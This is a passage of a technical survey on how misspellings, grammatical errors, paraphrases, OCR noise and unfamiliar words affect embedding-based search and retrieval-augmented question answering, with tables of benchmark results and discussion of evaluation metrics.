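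A low drop rate doesn't make a model the better choice. On DL-Typo, BM25 and the BERT-based model lose almost the same share of their clean scores, 60% and 61%, but the BERT-based model still scores 28.3 on the misspelled queries and BM25 only 21.2. The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread across queries. A drop rate of 10% can mean that every query lost a tenth of its score, or that one query in ten lost all of it. Some queries do lose everything, as when Penha and colleagues' program changed "what is theraderm used for" to "what is thrraderm used for" and a BERT-based ranker's score fell from 1 to 0.

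These scores depend on which documents people have judged, because evaluators usually count unjudged documents as irrelevant. If noisy queries retrieve more unjudged documents, the damage looks worse than it is. Penha and colleagues checked for this and found slightly more judged documents in the first ten results after the queries were altered, so unjudged documents don't explain the drop in scores they measured. The problem is more serious in DL-Typo. Zhuang and colleagues warn that models outside the original seven may return relevant passages that nobody graded. Queries rewritten by a language model could also be scored too low for this reason, since none of the seven models searched with them.

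Researchers can avoid relevance judgements altogether by measuring the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and the noisy text. This is cheap and works on any text. But raw cosines are hard to compare between models, so Hagen and colleagues adjust the value:

adjusted cosine = (cos − μ) / (1 − μ)

Here μ is the expected cosine of two random texts, estimated as the average over pairs of queries in the test set. An adjusted value of 1 still means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means the two texts are no more alike than random ones.

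Suppose that a misspelled query has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with its clean version in three models. On the TREC DL 2019 queries, μ was 0.036 for SBERT, a small BERT-based model, 0.555 for E5-Mistral and 0.731 for CharacterBERT. The adjusted values are then:

| Model | μ | Raw cosine | Adjusted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.036 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.555 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.731 | 0.80 | 0.26 |

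At the same raw score, SBERT has kept most of the meaning and CharacterBERT has lost most of it. The adjustment also matters when comparing a single model before and after training. When Hagen and colleagues tuned the instruction that E5-Mistral receives with each query, its μ fell from 0.555 to 0.243. If the adjusted cosine had been 0.80 both times, the raw cosine would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.85, making the model seem less robust after tuning.

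Even the adjusted cosine measures only how far a vector has moved, not in which direction, so it can't replace a test of the ranking.

### Scoring a repair

The recovery share is the part of the loss that a repair wins back:

recovery share = (repaired − noisy) / (clean − noisy)

Zhuang and Zuccon replaced BERT with CharacterBERT and trained it to give passages the same scores for a misspelled query as for the clean one. The BERT-based model scores 72.2 on clean queries and 28.3 on the misspelled DL-Typo queries. Their system scores 47.3 on the misspelled queries, so its recovery share is (47.3 − 28.3) / (72.2 − 28.3), or 43%.

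With artificial errors, the same calculation gives 71% on TREC DL 2019 and 62% on TREC DL 2020. One likely reason for the better result is that the same five operations produced both the training errors and the test errors. Results on artificial errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well such training works for real users.

The recovery share can fall below zero if the repair lowers the score further, and can exceed 100% if a rewrite adds useful words that the clean query lacked. It is also unreliable when the noise lowers the score only slightly. If a model scores 0.70 on clean text and 0.69 on noisy text, a repair that raises the score to 0.71 has a recovery share of 200%, though the gain is only 0.02.

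It also leaves out what the repair does to text that had nothing wrong with it. A spell-checker may "correct" a drug name, and a language model may rephrase a query that was already precise. Testing for this is simple. Researchers run the clean queries through the same repair and compare the scores with those of the untouched queries. If a fraction f of queries is noisy, the average change in score across all queries is

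f × (repaired − noisy) − (1 − f) × (clean − clean after repair)

On clean DL-Typo queries, the CharacterBERT system scores 70.6, which is 1.6 points below BERT. The difference is not statistically significant. If it is real, the system's gain of 19.0 points on queries with errors would raise the average score only where more than about 8% of queries have errors (1.6 / (19.0 + 1.6)). For a repair with the same gain that lost 5 points on clean queries, the threshold would be about 21%. Estimates of the share of queries with typing errors run from about 14% to 26%, so such a repair could easily make a search engine worse on average despite a good recovery share.

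### What SAGE's scores measure

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) is a benchmark that compares five commercial embedding models with four older measures of text similarity. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011 out of 1 for robustness to noise, which the paper describes as "only 1.1% robustness". This score is not the share of performance the model keeps when text contains typing errors, so it does not mean that such errors destroy 99% of the model's performance.

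The robustness test uses about 48,500 long documents, each with a summary. Some changes to the documents are meant to leave the meaning intact. They capitalize a quarter of the letters at random, delete every tenth character, or replace the letters e, i, a and o with digits, so that "medical report" becomes "m3d1c4l r3p0rt". Others are meant to alter the meaning, for instance by shuffling the sentences or the words. The model should rank the superficially damaged text as most similar to the original document, the summary second and the text with altered meaning last.

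According to the paper's main text, a document counts as a success only if its three versions are all ranked in the right order. But the appendix describes an average over three comparisons (damaged text above summary, summary above altered text, damaged text above altered text). The published scores fit the appendix better. Of the 27 scores for individual methods and document types, none is above 0.335 and eight lie between 0.316 and 0.335. Averaging would produce this ceiling of about one third if one comparison nearly always succeeded and the other two nearly always failed.

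Under either reading, 0.011 means that text-embedding-3-small hardly ever put the versions in the required order. The score doesn't measure how much worse the model would be at finding or classifying documents. The required order is also questionable, because a news article with its sentences shuffled is still about the same events, and a search engine would be right to treat it as very similar to the original. The model loses points for treating the two as similar, even if it tolerates misspellings well. The "superficial" damage is also much heavier than ordinary typing errors, since replacing four common vowels with digits affects nearly every word.

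SAGE's separate retrieval score comes closer to measuring performance. Goel and colleagues take BEIR, a collection of 18 search test sets, and alter every document in 18 ways. Only three of these alterations damage the letters. Three more shuffle words or sentences or add and remove negations, six insert meaningless filler text, and six delete part of the document. For each alteration, they divide the nDCG@10 after the change by the nDCG@10 before it. The score is the harmonic mean of the 18 ratios, which gives extra weight to the lowest. If a model kept 90% of its nDCG@10 under 17 alterations and 10% under the last, the ordinary average would be 0.86 and the harmonic mean 0.62.

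| Method | Robustness | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio (matching letters) | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.404 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 | 0.417 | 0.504 |
| BM25 | 0.283 | 0.240 | 0.399 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 | 0.457 | 0.524 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.229 | 0.411 | 0.492 |
| ROUGE (shared words and word pairs) | 0.178 | 0.200 | 0.402 |
| Jaccard similarity (shared tokens) | 0.163 | 0.280 | 0.423 |
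| embed-v4.0 | 0.070 | 0.389 | 0.458 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 | 0.426 | 0.474 |

The best retrieval score, 0.457, therefore reflects several kinds of damage combined, so it can't be used to measure how much of the loss came from misspelled text. Robustness and retrieval scores also rank the methods differently. Text-embedding-3-small is last in robustness and second in retrieval, while the Levenshtein ratio, which only compares letters, is first in robustness and last in retrieval.

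The overall score averages these two with three others, for clustering, agreement with human preferences and "information sensitivity". Jaccard similarity scores 0.905 on information sensitivity, while the best embedding model scores 0.794, partly because of how the test defines the right answer. Under that definition, adding filler equal to a proportion p of a document's length should reduce the similarity to 1/(1 + p). Jaccard similarity divides the number of different tokens that two texts share by the number that occur in either. If a text has n different tokens and the filler adds pn new ones, this is n/(n + pn), which equals 1/(1 + p). An embedding model would lose points if meaningless filler left its similarity scores unchanged.

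### What the usual tests leave out

Li and colleagues point out that the same recipe for adding errors can be harsher on one test set than another, because one error matters more in a short query. They put one misspelling into each query, which affects a sixth of the words in a typical MS MARCO query but only about an eighteenth in HotpotQA, a set of long, complex questions. A model's lower drop rate on HotpotQA may reflect the length of the questions, so it is safest to use drop rates to compare models on the same test set.

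Making the number of errors proportional to length solves only part of this problem. MULTYPO multiplies the chosen error rate by the number of words and rounds the result. At a rate of 10%, a six-word query gets one error (0.6 rounded up), an actual rate of 17%, and a four-word query gets none.

Programs that skip stopwords misspell only content words, so their results represent harmful errors better than average ones. Repeating a test with new random errors, as Zhuang and Zuccon did ten times and Li and colleagues did five times, averages out the random choice of word and letter. But it adds no new queries, and TREC DL 2019 has only 43.

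Most tests also damage the queries and leave the documents clean. This suits searches of edited web pages, but not of patient forums or scanned archives, where the documents have errors too. With clean documents, correcting the spelling of a query nearly always brings it closer to the relevant text. If the relevant post says "byopsi", the benefit is less certain, and these tests can't show whether repairing the documents would work better. SAGE damages documents, but it uses artificial changes and doesn't score misspelling separately. Li and colleagues' document test used texts that an attacker had designed to appear in the results, not texts with ordinary mistakes.

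The tests also don't cover all four kinds of fault equally. Some of Penha and colleagues' ten methods break grammar by swapping words or removing stopwords, but people don't often make mistakes like "medical is durable what equipment consist of". None of the methods introduces a term the model has never seen, and a query that has lost the information needed to understand it would fail the researchers' check for unchanged meaning.

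## How much performance misspellings and grammatical errors cost

A single misspelled word in a short web query lowers the search scores of some embedding models by about a tenth and those of others by more than two fifths. Grammatical errors usually reduce scores less. Correction can recover at most what the errors took away, because even a perfect corrector only restores the clean text.

### Re-ranking with misspelled queries

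Hagen and colleagues compared five embedding models on the TREC DL 2019 queries, using Penha and colleagues' three kinds of misspelling. SBERT and AnglE are BERT-based models, CharacterBERT had special training on typos, E5-Mistral has seven billion parameters, and Ada v2 is a commercial model from OpenAI. Each model ranked 1,000 passages per query. The table gives nDCG@10, with the range over the three kinds of misspelling.

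| Model | Clean | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.70 | 0.52–0.60 |
| AnglE | 0.70 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Ada v2 | 0.69 | 0.58–0.61 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.69 | 0.60–0.66 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.64 | 0.56–0.60 |

On average, SBERT and AnglE lost about 20% of their clean score, Ada v2 lost 14%, and E5-Mistral and CharacterBERT lost 9% each. CharacterBERT had the lowest clean score, so despite its small loss it averaged 0.58 on misspelled queries, below the 0.63 of E5-Mistral, which had no special training on typos. With only 43 queries, none of E5-Mistral's three losses was statistically significant, but all three were on the 200 questions of ANTIQUE, where they again averaged about 9%.

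These figures probably understate the loss in an ordinary search, because BM25 had already selected the 1,000 passages using the correctly spelled query. Hagen and colleagues also tested older ranking models based on BERT and T5, giving the misspelled query to both BM25 and the ranking model. Typos then caused much larger losses, especially on TREC DL 2019. Zhuang and Zuccon used a BERT-based model to search the whole collection and saw a loss of 51% on artificially misspelled versions of the same queries. Their model was trained differently from SBERT, so selecting passages with the correctly spelled query may explain only part of the gap between 51% and SBERT's 20%.

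### Searching the whole collection

Li and colleagues had eight embedding models search whole collections using queries with one misspelled word each. They used MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA, which contains questions about finance. The MS MARCO test has 6,980 queries, so chance affects the results much less than in TREC DL 2019.

Contriever and BGE-M3 are encoder-only models. Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose models built on large language models, and take a short description of the task with each query. DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also built on language models, but their developers trained them for searches that require reasoning, such as finding a theorem that helps solve a mathematics problem. The scores below are nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, multiplied by 100. The last column is the clean score minus the loss.

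| Model | Clean score | Loss from one misspelling | Score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 40.7 | about 42% | 24 |
| BGE-M3 | 38.4 | about 17% | 32 |
| Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 43.7–46.0 | 6–12% | 38–43 |
| DIVER, ReasonEmbed | 31.4 and 32.3 | about 27% | 23–24 |

When a query contains a misspelled word, the three general-purpose models still score about as well as or better than BGE-M3 does on clean text. One of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, remains near the top of the English MTEB leaderboard.

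Training on untidy web text, the explanation Li and colleagues suggest, probably doesn't account for all of the general-purpose models' robustness. ReasonEmbed and Qwen3-Embedding-8B both started as eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 language models, so they should have learned from much the same web text, yet ReasonEmbed loses at least twice as much performance. The later training that turns a language model into an embedding model apparently matters too.

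The gap between models was smaller on Natural Questions, where Contriever lost about 24% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B about 10%. On FiQA the differences were smaller still, and the results varied more from run to run.

If one query in five contains an error like these, the average loss over all MS MARCO searches is about 8% for Contriever and between 1% and 2.5% for the general-purpose models. A corrector can therefore improve results much less for these newer models, and any harm it does to error-free queries more easily cancels the benefit.

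### Model size and the spread of vectors

Qwen3's embedding models come in three sizes, so the effect of size can be compared within one family. On Natural Questions, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 17.4% of its score when a misspelling was added, while the largest, with 8 billion, lost 10.1%. Larger models also lost less when Li and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or removed stopwords. Size helped less, and less consistently, when words were swapped or queries were rephrased.

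Tao and colleagues provide further evidence from smaller models. They fitted the fall in each model's sentence-similarity score to the curve e^(−kε), where ε is the share of characters replaced at random, so a higher k means a faster fall. Their set includes three pairs of related models:

| Pair | k, smaller model | k, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM (23 and 33 million parameters) | 8.38 | 8.34 |
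| bge (110 and 335 million) | 8.70 | 7.97 |
| e5 (110 and 335 million) | 7.41 | 7.21 |

The larger model does better in every pair, but the differences are small compared with those between families. The most robust of the nine models, gtr-t5-base, has only 110 million parameters and a k of 5.68. E5-Mistral, with seven billion parameters, has a k of 10.01, worse than all nine. Two differences between the tests may explain why E5-Mistral did well in Hagen and colleagues' test but not in this one. Misspellings can move its vectors a long way without changing its rankings much, and such movement should hurt it more in a similarity test, which compares the vectors directly. Tao and colleagues also damaged far more of each text.

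Li and colleagues found that how tightly a model packs its document vectors predicted its losses better than any other property they tried. Across seven models, this tightness correlated with losses from misspellings at 0.91 on MS MARCO, 0.92 on Natural Questions and 0.75 on HotpotQA.

Seven models are very few for estimating a correlation. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.50 to 0.99, and the interval for 0.75 extends down to about zero. The models also differ in other ways, such as their training data, and one of those differences may cause both the tightly packed vectors and the losses.

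Two other measures were less useful. How evenly a model uses the dimensions of its embedding space had no consistent relation to losses from altered queries. The spectral norm reflects how strongly a network's layers can amplify a small change in their input. Its correlation with losses from misspellings ranged from 0.21 to 0.47 and was never statistically significant.

Li and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to spread its vectors out, but this brought no consistent gain in robustness. In a separate experiment, they changed the same model's attention to work in both directions, as it does in GTE, the most stable model overall. This brought no consistent gain either, though they note that such a conversion may need far more training than they gave it. A developer can still use tightly packed vectors as a quick warning sign when choosing a model, but spreading them out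 is not a proven remedy.

### Word order and missing words

Most tests of embedding models imitate bad grammar crudely, by swapping two words or removing stopwords. Swapping does little harm. In Hagen and colleagues' test on TREC DL 2019, it lowered the five models' scores by 4% to 10%, and only Ada v2's loss was statistically significant.

The effect of missing stopwords depends on the kind of query. Removing them lowered scores by at most 3% on TREC DL 2019, but by 11% to 24% on ANTIQUE, whose queries are full questions. The percentages below are calculated from scores rounded to two decimals, so they may be off by two or three points.

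| Model | Loss on ANTIQUE: misspelling | No stopwords | Two words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| AnglE | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| Ada v2 | 16% | 24% | 8% |
| E5-Mistral | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| CharacterBERT | 10% | 17% | 7% |

For three of the five models, losing stopwords such as "how" and "to" hurt performance more than a misspelling did. Hagen and colleagues point to earlier research in which transformers used stopwords to gather information about the surrounding text. Stopwords can also change the meaning of a phrase, as in "travel to Rome" and "travel from Rome". CharacterBERT had the second-largest loss from missing stopwords, even though its developers had trained it to withstand typos.

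Li and colleagues also found that the loss depended on the type of query. Removing stopwords lowered their models' performance by 3% to 10% on MS MARCO, where many queries are already strings of keywords. BGE-M3 lost about 20.5% on Natural Questions and 16% on HotpotQA, more than any other model.

Swapping words lowered Contriever's performance on Natural Questions by only about 3%, while several of the models built on language models lost more. One possible reason is that in most of these models, each token's representation depends only on the text up to that token, so moving a word changes the context for every token between its old and new positions. GTE, whose attention works in both directions, lost about as little as the encoder-only models. But this explanation is still unproven, because the attempt to convert the small Qwen3 model failed.

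Tao and colleagues randomly deleted words from the queries of SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that a system must match with research abstracts. Nine small models kept 92% to 97% of their nDCG@10 when one word in ten was missing, but only 56% to 77% when one character in ten was replaced. The claims average about 12 words, so the deletions removed little more than one word from each, while the character errors probably damaged around five. The two results therefore don't show whether a missing word does more harm than a misspelled one. They do show that losing one word from a fairly long query lowers nDCG@10 only slightly on average, even though the deletions sometimes removed important words as well as stopwords.

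### Spelling and grammar in question answering

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system fetches passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. An error in the question can make the search fail or make the language model misread the question. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tried to separate these two effects. They tested three language models and four search methods on questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the biomedical dataset BioASQ, with typos in 10% or 25% of the words.

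Typos sharply lowered the language models' accuracy when they had to answer from memory. When the researchers supplied the correct passages, accuracy mostly recovered, especially at the lower error rate. This suggests that in a complete system, much of the harm from typos comes from worse search results. The correlations for one system, which combined the embedding model BGE-base with Llama-3.1-8B, support this. On Natural Questions with 25% typos, changes in answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in search results, but only 0.03 with changes in the language model's accuracy when it had the correct passages. On BioASQ the two correlations were closer, at 0.23 and 0.12.

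BGE-base and Contriever lost more from typos than BM25 did, whereas on DL-Typo, BM25 and a BERT-based model lost almost the same share of their scores. Query length may explain the difference. BM25 in effect ignores a misspelled word that occurs in no document, and HotpotQA's long questions contain plenty of other words to match. An embedding model still processes the fragments of the misspelled word, which can distort the query's vector. In a short query, the misspelled word may be the only distinctive one, which leaves BM25 nothing useful to match. Perçin and colleagues also found that adding unnecessary detail to a question hurt BM25 more than the embedding models.

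*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the effects of spelling and grammatical errors on systems that decide for themselves when to search. One method, DRAGIN, searches when the language model seems uncertain about its next words. In the other, Search-o1, the language model writes its own search queries while it reasons. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer when the systems searched with Contriever. 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require facts from several articles, while SQuAD questions require only one article.

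| Questions | Language model | Method | Clean | Spelling errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | DRAGIN | 37.6 | 23.0 | 35.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | Search-o1 | 20.2 | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | QwQ-32B | DRAGIN | 26.6 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | QwQ-32B | Search-o1 | 59.2 | 45.8 | 54.6 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | DRAGIN | 27.6 | 17.6 | 24.4 |
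| SQuAD | Llama-3.1-8B | Search-o1 | 16.4 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| SQuAD | QwQ-32B | DRAGIN | 27.2 | 22.4 | 27.0 |
| SQuAD | QwQ-32B | Search-o1 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 32.6 |

Spelling errors lowered scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points, and grammatical errors by 2.4. In the first row, spelling errors lowered the score by 39% relative to clean text, and grammatical errors by 5%. Grammatical errors did more harm than spelling errors in only two cases, both with Search-o1 on SQuAD. Each test used 500 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about two points, and the small differences in individual rows may be due to chance.

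These figures measure the quality of the answers, which depends on more than the search. Spelling errors also made the systems more likely to skip a search they needed. With Search-o1, the language model may correct a misspelling when it writes its own query, so Contriever may never receive the error. A simpler baseline that makes no such decisions and searches with BM25 gave a similar result. Over six sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.9% on clean questions, 26.6% with spelling errors and 35.5% with grammatical errors.

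The misspellings were more severe than the grammatical errors. In the example that Jang and colleagues give, the misspelled version of a 12-word question has five damaged words: "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri (1996 Film )?" The ungrammatical version, "Who are the childs of the director from film Mukhyamantri 1996?", keeps nearly every important word recognizable, and even "childs" contains "child". Grammatical errors typically leave important words recognizable, which probably explains why they do less harm.

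The language model that added the grammatical errors may also have made some questions clearer by supplying structure they lacked, which would have hidden part of the harm from the bad grammar. On Natural Questions, all three methods that used Llama and BM25 answered the ungrammatical versions more accurately than the originals. DRAGIN's accuracy, for example, rose from 41.8% to 44.9%. Accuracy on these questions also rose when the same model rewrote them informally or as statements.

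### The cost of different words for the same thing

Newer models handle misspellings much better than older ones, but they still have trouble when a query uses unexpected words. On MS MARCO, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the scores of the models in Li and colleagues' study by 22% to 27%, with little difference between old and new. For the general-purpose models, this drop is about two to four times as large as the drop from a misspelling, though Contriever loses more from a misspelling.

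| Change to an MS MARCO query | Loss |
|---|---|
| One misspelled word, Contriever | about 42% |
| One misspelled word, general-purpose models built on language models | 6–12% |
| One word replaced by a synonym, all models | 22–27% |
| Whole query rephrased, all models | 13–20% |
| Stopwords removed, all models | 3–10% |

The figure for synonyms is probably too high, because the replacements were often poor. One of Li and colleagues' examples changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". They took some of their synonyms from WordNet, and Penha and colleagues had already checked replacements from WordNet by hand and rejected most of them.

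Hagen and colleagues used only the replacements that had passed this check, and none of their five models showed a statistically significant drop in performance from synonyms on TREC DL 2019. That test was small, with only 16 valid queries for WordNet, and the passages had again been picked using a clean query. How much a good synonym lowers performance therefore remains uncertain, though the drop may well be below 22%.

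Rephrasing by people can also lower accuracy considerably. Jang and colleagues asked 12 researchers to rephrase questions without changing what they asked. With DRAGIN, Llama-3.1-8B and Contriever, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 17.9% for the rephrased questions, compared with 23.0% for questions with spelling errors. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers rephrased only 100 of the 500 questions in each set. The rephrased questions were shorter than the originals, and shortening a question may remove words that the search depends on.

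*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) provides the best evidence about recent embedding models. They used a language model to rewrite the texts in 32 datasets, covering 42 languages, and tested 16 embedding models on the rewritten texts. The rewrites changed a text's wording, style, length or language but did not add misspellings. Scores on English datasets fell by 4.6 points on average, excluding the translations.

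Larger models scored higher, but rewriting the text did not lower their scores any less. Across different sizes of Qwen3, Harrier and F2LLM, the gap between original and rewritten English text, with translations included, stayed at about five points in most cases. By contrast, misspellings lowered the largest Qwen3 model's score much less than the smallest's.

Changes in meaning explain some of the loss. When people rated the similarity of sentence pairs before and after paraphrasing, 12% of their ratings changed by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 5. But Frank and Afli found that, for most kinds of rewrite, people's ratings of faithfulness were only weakly related to how far the text's vector moved. The vector often moved far even when people thought the text had kept its meaning.

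The losses were smaller outside English. Four multilingual models lost 4.4 points on the English datasets and 2.3 on the multilingual ones, again without the translations. The datasets differ in content, so Frank and Afli also translated one English similarity test into German. With translations included, multilingual models lost 7.7 points on the English version and 6.1 on the German one, so content does not explain the whole difference.

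These results don't show how much typos reduce embedding models' performance in other languages. Zhao and colleagues tested 12 languages but no embedding models. Losses in English may be a poor guide to losses in less common languages, where many tokenizers already split correctly spelled words into several pieces.

### Errors in stored documents

A typing error in a query affects only that search, but an error in a stored document can affect every search that should find the document. Many document errors come from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text. OCR may read "rn" as "m", drop the space between two words or read straight across two columns.

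Documents have some protection because they repeat their important words. Suppose text-recognition software misreads 2% of characters at random. A 12-letter word such as "prednisolone" then has about a 22% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.98¹²), compared with 10% for a five-letter word. If the drug's name appears three times, the chance that all three are damaged is only about 1%. The actual risk is higher because errors tend to cluster on badly printed pages. A form or an invoice may also contain an important name only once.

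*Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) summarizes several studies that found OCR errors harmful. One introduced OHRBench, which tests RAG systems on documents with different amounts of OCR noise, and found that even the best OCR software often failed to produce a good collection of text to search. Another, MultiOCR-QA, tested language models on scanned text in several languages and found that wrong characters made the models' answers significantly less accurate.

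Errors in layout can matter as much as wrong letters. *Revise* (2026) describes a model that corrects OCR text before an embedding model processes it. On two collections of document images, VisualMRC and DUDE, the corrected text gave better search results than the raw OCR output. Correcting spacing and segmentation helped substantially, and for some documents, fixing column alignment alone brought a large gain. A missing space joins two words into a string that the tokenizer may split in the wrong places. When software reads across columns, every word may be correct, but attention mixes information from unrelated sentences.

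Correction also caused damage in these tests. Correctors that specialized in one type of error sometimes changed text that needed no correction, especially in collections where that error was rare. A corrector trained on many types of error did better.

Scanning errors can also distort comparisons between search methods. *Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) examined why lexical retrieval does poorly on collections with many languages or complicated page layouts, and found that better transcription alone closed most of the gap that earlier work had attributed to word matching. Some of the apparent advantage of newer search methods on scanned pages may therefore come from running BM25 on badly transcribed text.

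OCR errors probably harm some embedding models more than others. Tao and colleagues simulated typical OCR confusions and found that the scores of their nine models varied by 10.2% of the mean, compared with 2.2% when they deleted words. They conclude that search systems based on embeddings have the most to gain from spell-checking and OCR correction, because character errors harm them much more than missing words do. Their models all had at most 335 million parameters, so a collection owner who uses a larger model would need to test it on a sample of the actual scans, before and after correction, to find out whether this advice applies.

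## Words the embedding model did not see in training

Correcting the spelling does not help with a new term, such as the name of a recent drug. Researchers often call such terms "out of vocabulary", which for older models means that the word has no vector. Current models can always build a vector from subword tokens, so for them the phrase means that the vector may have little to do with the word's meaning.

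### Words with no vector

Word2Vec and GloVe, the standard methods before BERT, give each word on a fixed list one vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. A word that isn't on the list has no vector, so software has to skip it or use a vector of zeros.

Even very long word lists have gaps. In *On Self-improving Token Embeddings*, Kubek, Pokharel and colleagues (2025) searched a set of Word2Vec vectors, trained on Google News and covering three million English words, for the 3,466 distinct words in US storm reports from 1993. They found no vector for 594 of them (17%). The British spelling "behaviour", from another text, had no vector either. They filled such gaps by adding up the vectors of the surrounding words.

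Vocabulary lists also go out of date. Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, collected words that had recently become common in books, newspapers and tweets, and most of them had no vector in a Word2Vec model trained on older text. Retraining adds the missing words. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) presents GloVe vectors retrained in 2024, which cover "covid", "chatgpt" and "airpods". In one test of word similarity, however, only the new vectors agreed with people's ratings on 70 word pairs, while only the 2014 vectors agreed on 197.

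### How fastText builds a vector from letters

FastText, an extension of Word2Vec that Facebook researchers published in 2016, can form a vector for any word. It adds a marker to each end of the word and cuts the result into every possible string of three to six characters. During training, each string g gets its own vector z. The vector of an unlisted word w is the average over its set of strings G:

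v(w) = (1/|G|) Σ z(g)

The drug name "voxelotor" has 11 characters including its two markers, and it yields 30 strings, such as "vox", "oxel" and "elotor". Ten of the 30 also occur in "voxel", the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. If fastText had never seen the drug's name, a third of the name's vector would come from strings it shares with a computer graphics term.

The method works better for words whose parts have stable meanings. In "hyperkalemia" (too much potassium in the blood), "hyper" suggests excess and "emia" suggests blood. But "hypokalemia" (too little potassium) contains most of the same strings and means the opposite.

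Ahmed, Wu and Botev (2025), in *Evaluating Embedding Frameworks for Scientific Domain*, measured how much of a word's meaning these strings capture. They trained Word2Vec and fastText on about 2.5 million scientific abstracts and compared the models' similarity scores for 566 pairs of medical terms with ratings by health professionals. In 189 of the pairs, at least one word was missing from the training vocabulary. The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and the ratings.

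| Method | Both words listed | At least one word unlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, whole words | 0.51 | no score |
| Word2Vec, subword tokens | 0.22–0.37 | 0.23–0.29 |
| fastText | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The spelling of a medical term outside the model's vocabulary evidently gives some information about its meaning, but less than the model has for words in its vocabulary. A benchmark can hide poor handling of unfamiliar words. Word2Vec ranked first overall on this dataset because its score left out the pairs it could not handle, a third of the total.

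FastText did worse than Word2Vec on whole sentences. On a general test of sentence similarity, its correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.66 for Word2Vec. Ahmed and colleagues point out that their Word2Vec model had a vocabulary of 1.4 million words, so few words were missing, and that the rest of a sentence usually makes up for a missing word.

BERT and two related models scored only 0.17 to 0.20 on the medical word pairs. These models depend on context, which a single word does not provide. They also had no contrastive training, so their scores are weak evidence of how current embedding models would perform.

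### Close in spelling, far in meaning

A subword model has much the same problem as fastText. It can combine the pieces of a new name, but it has not learned what the name refers to, so it tends to place the name near words with similar spellings.

*RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "In what city was John XIX born?" John XIX was a pope born in Rome, but the first passage Contriever returned was about John X of Antioch, a church leader born in Syria in 1955. Such names are rare in training data, so the model mainly matches the common word "John" and misses the small difference that identifies the person.

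Some names resemble others with a similar meaning. Drugs whose names end in "-tinib" block enzymes called kinases and mostly treat cancer, so a model should give a new "-tinib" name an embedding roughly similar to those of the others. Brand names and slang follow no such system. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes the Korean slang word *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence and keeps one syllable from each of three words. A model that has not learned the abbreviation would have to recover the missing syllables.

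An old word can also gain a new meaning, as "transformer" did when it became the name of a type of neural network. An embedding model trained before then represents the word well, but only in its older senses, such as electrical equipment or toys. A developer who looks for new terms by checking which words the tokenizer splits would miss such words.

The surrounding sentence can supply meaning that the embedding model can't get from an unfamiliar word. In "Patients with sickle-cell disease took voxelotor to raise their haemoglobin", the other words place the text near other texts about treating sickle-cell disease, even if the drug's name adds nothing. In the query "voxelotor side effects", the other words indicate only that something has side effects.

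That query may still find the right page, because the name splits into the same tokens in both the query and the document. The model only has to distinguish the name from similar names to match them. When the wording differs, the model must have learned what the name means, for example when the user types "voxelotor" and the best page mentions only "a new sickle-cell drug".

### Searching for rare names

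There seems to be no published test of embedding models on words newer than their training data. Existing benchmarks of new words test whether language models can define them, translate them or fill gaps with them. The closest substitutes are tests of search for rare names, which the embedding model may have seen a few times in training.

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a test set built from facts in Wikidata, a public database. A typical question is "Where was Arve Furset born?" The dense retrieval models of the time did far worse than lexical retrieval on these questions. They handled uncommon names well only if their training data included the same form of question.

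Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models, on EntityQuestions and a similar set called PopQA. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first ten passages contained the answer. In their data, rare names have a frequency of 10 to 100, and common names have a frequency above 10,000.

| Method | PopQA, rare | PopQA, common | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, common |
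|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 57.3 |
| BGE | 53.9 | 82.4 | 44.7 | 60.9 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 89.9 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 53.8 | 88.7 | 49.3 | 70.5 |

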